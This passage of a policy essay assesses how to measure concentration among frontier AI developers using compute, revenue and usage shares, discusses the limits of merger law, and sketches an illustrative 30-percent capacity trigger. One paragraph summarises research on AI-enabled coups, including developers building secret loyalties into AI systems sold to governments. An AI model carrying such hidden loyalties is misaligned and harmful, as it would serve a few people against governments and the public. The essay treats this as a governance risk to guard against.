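| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 10.0% |

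The evidence behind these rows is uneven. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw, and Epoch AI calculated how many chips that would run. The main figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats as possibly biased. Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising, and Google rents many out, so Epoch AI estimated what share of the chips their AI laboratories get. The figures appeared in September 2026, nine months after the date they describe.

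A developer could lower its measured capacity without giving up any business. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's capacity. Other developers could also move more of their sales to a partner that runs the models on its own machines, and Google could reclassify some of its laboratory's work as part of its search business.

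Chips are easier to track than their use, because chip companies publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* provides quarterly estimates, most with an upper bound about twice the lower bound. Working out who bought the chips takes more guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Ownership is also a poor guide to who develops AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity.

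Revenue shares depend on how companies account for their sales, even though auditors check the figures. Suppose customers spend $10 billion directly with each of two developers, and another $5 billion on each developer's models through a cloud company. One developer counts all its cloud sales as revenue and reports $15 billion. The other counts a fifth of them and reports $11 billion. Their shares of the combined revenue are 58 and 42 percent, although customers spent the same on both. Anthropic used the first method, and OpenAI used the second before 2026. Annual accounts also go out of date quickly in this industry. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

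Similarweb estimates monthly visits to chatbot websites. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's data to put ChatGPT at 56.6 percent of visits to the seven largest chatbots in October, Google's Gemini at 24.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 11.7 percent. The shares are different for phone apps, where Fortune (2026) reported 45.3 percent for ChatGPT, 25.2 percent for Gemini and 15.2 percent for Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. In *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, Similarweb warns that its data does not fit a single market-share number. Website visits don't include use by businesses that build a model into their own software. A company can also reduce its count by moving people from a website to an app or an operating system.

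None of these measures shows how much better the leader's models are. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. In September 2026, its *Data Insights* reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are not shares, so they can't be used to calculate an HHI. A lead measured in months is more useful. In October, the best model with openly published weights was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. But outsiders can test only models they can use, so a developer that keeps its best model to itself will appear to have a smaller lead than it has.

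### Above and below 1,800

The HHIs in the table are calculated from these estimates, so they are estimates too. The 1,800 threshold comes from the US merger guidelines and has no established meaning for computing capacity, but comparing the HHIs with it shows how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

| What is counted | Date | Estimated HHI | Above 1,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in use at the five developers | December 2025 | 2,220 | Yes |
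| The same capacity as a share of all AI computing in operation | December 2025 | 330, plus the other users | Almost certainly not |
| Ownership of AI chips | December 2025 | 1,150 to 1,560 | No |
| AI chips sold, by designer | Third quarter of 2025 | 4,280 | Yes |
| Visits to seven chatbot websites | October 2026 | 3,960 to 4,000 | Yes |
| Use of chatbot apps | Early 2026 | At least 2,900 | Yes |

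The top two rows use the same estimates for the same five companies, which together had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's best guess for the number in operation worldwide was about 16 million. The rest of that capacity ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, scientific software and other work. OpenAI's share falls from 28 percent of the five companies' total to 11 percent of the world total. The full index could still exceed 1,800, but only if one or two of the remaining users were far larger than OpenAI.

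The index for five firms is lowest when their shares are equal, and even then it is 2,000, so the figure for these five would have been above 1,800 however wrong the estimates were. The result therefore depends largely on how many companies are counted as frontier developers. Adding one more developer of SpaceXAI's size would lower the index to about 1,920, and adding two would lower it to about 1,680. The list could plausibly be longer, because Epoch AI does not know how much capacity Microsoft and Amazon give their own laboratories.

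Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 25 percent of the world's AI computing power. Five American companies, including Google, held 71 percent. Meta's share was about 11.5 percent. The range in the table covers every way of dividing the remainder that leaves Google the largest, assuming that no owner outside the five had more than 3 percent. In the sales row, Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia supplied 61 percent of the new computing power that quarter and Google 20 percent. That row covers the developers' suppliers, so it provides little information about competition among the developers.

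Usage shares can also change quickly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* gives figures that imply a fall in the HHI from about 6,100 to about 3,700, mostly because Gemini's share rose from 7 to 27 percent. A regulator that had imposed duties at the start of that year because ChatGPT seemed unassailable would have had difficulty defending that reasoning a year later, although the HHI was still far above any merger threshold.

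Measurement error is a bigger problem for a trigger based on changes in the index. If Google DeepMind's capacity were at the top of its interval and the other four were at their central estimates, the HHI for the five would be about 2,450, which is 230 points higher than with all five at their central estimates. The merger guidelines treat a rise of 100 points as significant, but nobody could tell from data this uncertain whether concentration had risen by that much.

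### What merger law does not supply

The US presumption applies only when two companies combine, and AI developers grow mostly without mergers. If OpenAI had doubled its capacity while the other four kept theirs constant, the index for the five would have risen by about 600 points, to 2,820. A merger between Anthropic and SpaceXAI would have added about 390 points, yet the presumption could apply only to the merger. US law also does not condemn a monopoly won with a better product. A trigger for AI would therefore have to depend on a company's status, as the EU's gatekeeper rules do.

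Basing the trigger on status rather than on a merger also means that most of the evidence no longer applies, because it concerns what happens to prices when two firms combine. A status trigger would have to use the level of concentration or one company's share, and in Nocke and Whinston's simulations the level added almost nothing to what the change in concentration already predicted. Demsetz's objection also applies fully to a company that grew because customers preferred its models.

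Market boundaries are harder to draw for AI than in most merger cases. A programmer may use one developer's model for code and another's for writing, while a bank may accept only models it can run on its own machines. The hypothetical monopolist test is hard to apply, as it was in Meta's case, because many people pay nothing and quality changes every few months. It is also unclear whether Chinese developers belong in the same market as American ones. Including them would lower the index, though perhaps not by much if it is based on computing capacity, because Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

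Sales data and user counts also miss models that a company uses only internally. If a developer's best model is helping to build the next one, its lead can grow while those figures stay the same. Capacity measures would include the chips used for this work, but would not show what the chips were doing.

The DMA requires a company to exceed the thresholds for three years, which is much too slow for this industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow sixteenfold in three years. OpenAI's capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years.

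Shares change more slowly than totals, since everyone is growing, but they can still change too quickly for a three-year test. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with 20 percent of the world's capacity between them and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Within five years they have about 80 percent. If the two are the same size, their contribution to the HHI rises from 200 points to about 3,200, passing 1,800 in the fourth year. At the same rates, they would hold all the world's capacity less than two years after passing 1,800, well before a three-year test was over. Chip production would limit their growth before then, but the timing problem would remain.

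Partnerships make it hard to decide whose capacity to count. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Counting that capacity as Anthropic's instead of SpaceXAI's in the December 2025 figures raises the index for the five by about 140 points. A merger with that effect in a market this concentrated would be presumed unlawful, but a rental contract does not trigger that presumption. In 2024 Britain's competition authority counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six technology companies. Licence-and-hire deals like Nvidia's with Groq create further links that ownership records do not show.

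### Competition and the ability to reverse course

A concentrated AI industry could do two kinds of harm. As in any concentrated industry, customers could pay more, get worse products or see less innovation. A society could also lose the ability to change course, because the people who control the leading systems have become too useful or too powerful for a government, court or electorate to overrule. Economists built the HHI to study the first kind of harm, and it can be badly misleading about the second.

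The HHI does not measure how much a government depends on a developer. Suppose five developers each have 20 percent of commercial sales, which gives an HHI of 2,000. One of them also runs the government's tax collection, benefit payments and cyber defence, and replacing it would take three years. A minister would find it hard to discipline that company, even though customers have plenty of choice. In another country, a single developer has 90 percent of sales, but every ministry can switch to a slightly older model within a month. The HHI there is above 8,100, yet the government has much more freedom to act than the first one.

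Measures of reversibility could therefore include how long public services would need to change supplier, how many months ahead the leading AI company is, and whether one executive can redirect its most capable systems without anyone else's approval. These are harder to measure than sales. High concentration can still contribute to the political problem, because a government with several comparable suppliers can more easily do without any one of them.

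The case for fixing a trigger in advance is also stronger for this kind of harm. When a court finds that a merger has raised prices, it can often still order the company to sell part of the business. Once a developer has become indispensable, officials may be afraid to act against it, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example ends up protecting the flood plain once people have built there. If a duty is enacted while several developers are still closely matched, officials won't have to impose it later on one that has become indispensable, though the government must still enforce it.

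### Proposals and who holds them

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed a trigger based on profits in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial share of world output. In their illustrative schedule, the developer would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

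If world output were $120 trillion, a company that made a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. One that made $2 trillion would owe 1 percent of $1.08 trillion plus 20 percent of $800 billion, or about $171 billion. The main reason to expect any company to sign is that the promise costs almost nothing at the time, because such profits are still unlikely. But profit is a late sign of dominance, since a developer that spends all its revenue on new data centres may dominate the industry for years without making a profit.

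Such a promise, like the bet in Schelling's story, binds only if nobody can cancel it, and OpenAI was able to cancel one. In 2019 it capped the returns of its first outside investors at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap in a restructuring in October 2025, before any investor's returns had come near it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied with the restructuring, obtained other commitments in exchange.

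In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that several layers of the AI industry, from chips to cloud computing to models, are concentrated or likely to become so. They want to revive older rules for railways, telephone networks and electricity companies and apply them to AI. Their remedies include keeping companies out of neighbouring layers, making them serve all customers on equal terms, and building public alternatives. Legislators would apply the duties to a whole layer without waiting for a particular company to pass a threshold. This avoids most of the measurement problem but also places duties on companies with little power.

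*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) recommends intervening mainly in the market for the most capable models. Training such a model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs comparatively little, so Vipra and Korinek expect this market to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. They want competition authorities to stop such a company from extending its position into the products built on its models. They also want regulators to set safety and quality standards, since customers could no longer enforce these by switching to a competitor. They expect stronger competition among less capable models and see less need for intervention there.

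*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a few people could seize power once AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse to take part. A company's leaders might have sole access to the most capable systems, or build secret loyalties into systems that a government then buys. The paper recommends rules on how institutions may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to comparable capabilities for more than one institution. A market-share threshold would address only the last of these, and only in part, because a company below the threshold could still have the best military model.

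### The case against a concentration trigger

Some people think fewer frontier developers would be safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's level of precaution determines the risk of disaster. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. A regulator can also inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building highly capable general AI first, and to help it instead.

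This is a good argument against breaking up developers only to reduce an index. It is a much weaker argument against making them report and submit to audits, which would be useful however many developers there were. The race model also leaves out what the winner does after winning. An authority that depends on one supplier may find it easy to inspect but hard to punish. Davidson and Hadshar weighed these considerations in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively decided against centralising development, mostly because of the power it would give whoever was in charge.

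Concentration can also save money. If two companies each spend $10 billion training models with almost the same abilities, a single company could have saved $10 billion. This is why Vipra and Korinek recommend supervising the leading models over splitting up their developers. Critics of any trigger can fairly add that the second $10 billion pays for a different approach that may turn out better, so nobody knows in advance how much of it is wasted. Both points are reasons to keep the consequences of crossing the threshold mild.

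A more practical worry is that duties protect the companies already at the top. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made this case against a California AI bill in 2024, arguing that it would burden start-ups and developers of open models. Compliance costs do weigh more on small companies. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, and 10 percent at one that earns $200 million. A trigger based on share avoids most of this problem because it exempts everyone except the leaders, whereas a compute threshold would also cover smaller companies once computing becomes cheap. But a share trigger gives a company just below the line less reason to grow.

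Duties in one country could also help developers in another. If the United States slowed its leading developer by a few months, a Chinese rival with an open model might catch up in some fields, because the best such model was only six or seven months behind in cyber skills. That risk depends on the duty, since a compulsory wait before training would delay a developer but a quarterly report and a yearly audit would not. A country can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell there, as the EU did with ByteDance, but not to a foreign developer that uses its best models only at home.

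### An illustrative design

The following design shows what a legislature would have to settle. No government has adopted it, and the numbers are examples.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | A developer's share of the computing capacity at all developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Number | 30 percent at the end of two consecutive quarters |
| Reporting duty | Every such developer reports its capacity within 30 days of the end of a quarter |
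| First consequence | For two years, a yearly outside audit of how the company uses its own models, and 30 days' notice before it takes over capacity, technology or a team from a rival |
| Rebuttal | Within 45 days, and only by showing an error in the count |
| Revision | Only the legislature can change the 30 percent; an agency updates the conversion between chips each year by a published formula |
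| Data source | Developers' reports, which the agency checks against reports from cloud companies and chip sellers |

The design uses a company's share because an HHI measures concentration across a whole market, not the position of any one company. If a small developer closed, the index would rise and every remaining company could acquire duties without having done anything. Fixing the list of developers by statute also removes the need to define a market. The operations threshold, taken from the three American state laws, determines only who must report.

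Suppose a developer has 28 percent of capacity at the end of March 2027, 31 percent at the end of June and 32 percent at the end of September. It must report the September figure by October 30. If it cannot show an error by December 14, its duties begin then, five and a half months after it first exceeded the threshold. The equivalent wait for the furniture marketplace in the DMA example was almost three years.

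Computing capacity is hard to hide because it requires chips, buildings and power supplies, and each rented chip would appear in two companies' reports. Deciding whose capacity it is would be harder. At Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, no developer had a 30 percent share. If Microsoft's machines for serving OpenAI's models were counted as OpenAI's and added a quarter to its capacity, OpenAI's share would have been about 33 percent. The statute would have to specify who counts such machines, and assigning capacity to whoever decides what runs on it seems the best rule. Microsoft would then report those machines itself if it qualified as a developer. But the rule would also give OpenAI a reason to leave more of the work of serving its models to Microsoft.

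The audit and notice duties would apply automatically once a company crossed the threshold, without an official opening a case. This makes the design a firmer commitment than the structural presumption, although someone would still have to fine a company that ignored the duties. A company could dispute only the arithmetic. It could not argue that it was efficient, that its lead was temporary or that its models were harmless. Such a strict rule is acceptable only because a false positive would do little harm. If crossing the threshold led to a ban on further growth, a fair legislature would have to allow those arguments, and the proceedings would soon resemble a merger trial.

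Writing the 30 percent threshold into a statute makes it hard to change, which strengthens the commitment but is risky in an industry that may look different in three years. A share needs less updating than a fixed amount of compute, because it does not rise when the whole industry grows. The list of reporting companies does need attention, because each newcomer that passes 10²⁶ operations would slightly reduce the leaders' shares. A leader might even help weak rivals onto the list to lower its own share. The legislature could limit this by counting only the ten largest companies.

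Capacity also doesn't measure how capable a company's models are. OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so a company with a popular free chatbot could cross the threshold while its models fell behind. A developer with better methods could lead the field with 20 percent of capacity and have no duties beyond the quarterly report. Counting only research capacity would fix part of this, but the same chips can serve customers by day and run experiments at night, and auditors would struggle to separate the two uses.

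There is also no evidence that harm begins at 30 percent. The Supreme Court used that figure in a 1963 case about a bank merger in Philadelphia, and no study connects any share of AI capacity with higher prices or weaker political control. This lack of evidence is the main reason to start with a duty to report information. Several years of comparable reports would let researchers test whether shares predict these harms. Today's estimates are too rough for that. A legislature could add heavier duties later, though by then a leading developer might have enough influence to prevent it.

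The political risk makes it important to decide who receives the reports, a question merger law rarely has to answer. If they go only to an agency that answers to the president, a president allied with the leading developer can ignore them, and one who wants sole control of its systems can use them as a guide. Also sending them to a legislative committee that includes the opposition, and to state attorneys general with the power to sue, would make it harder for one office to suppress a finding. More people would then see sensitive details, so the shared version would have to leave out the developer's security measures and model weights.
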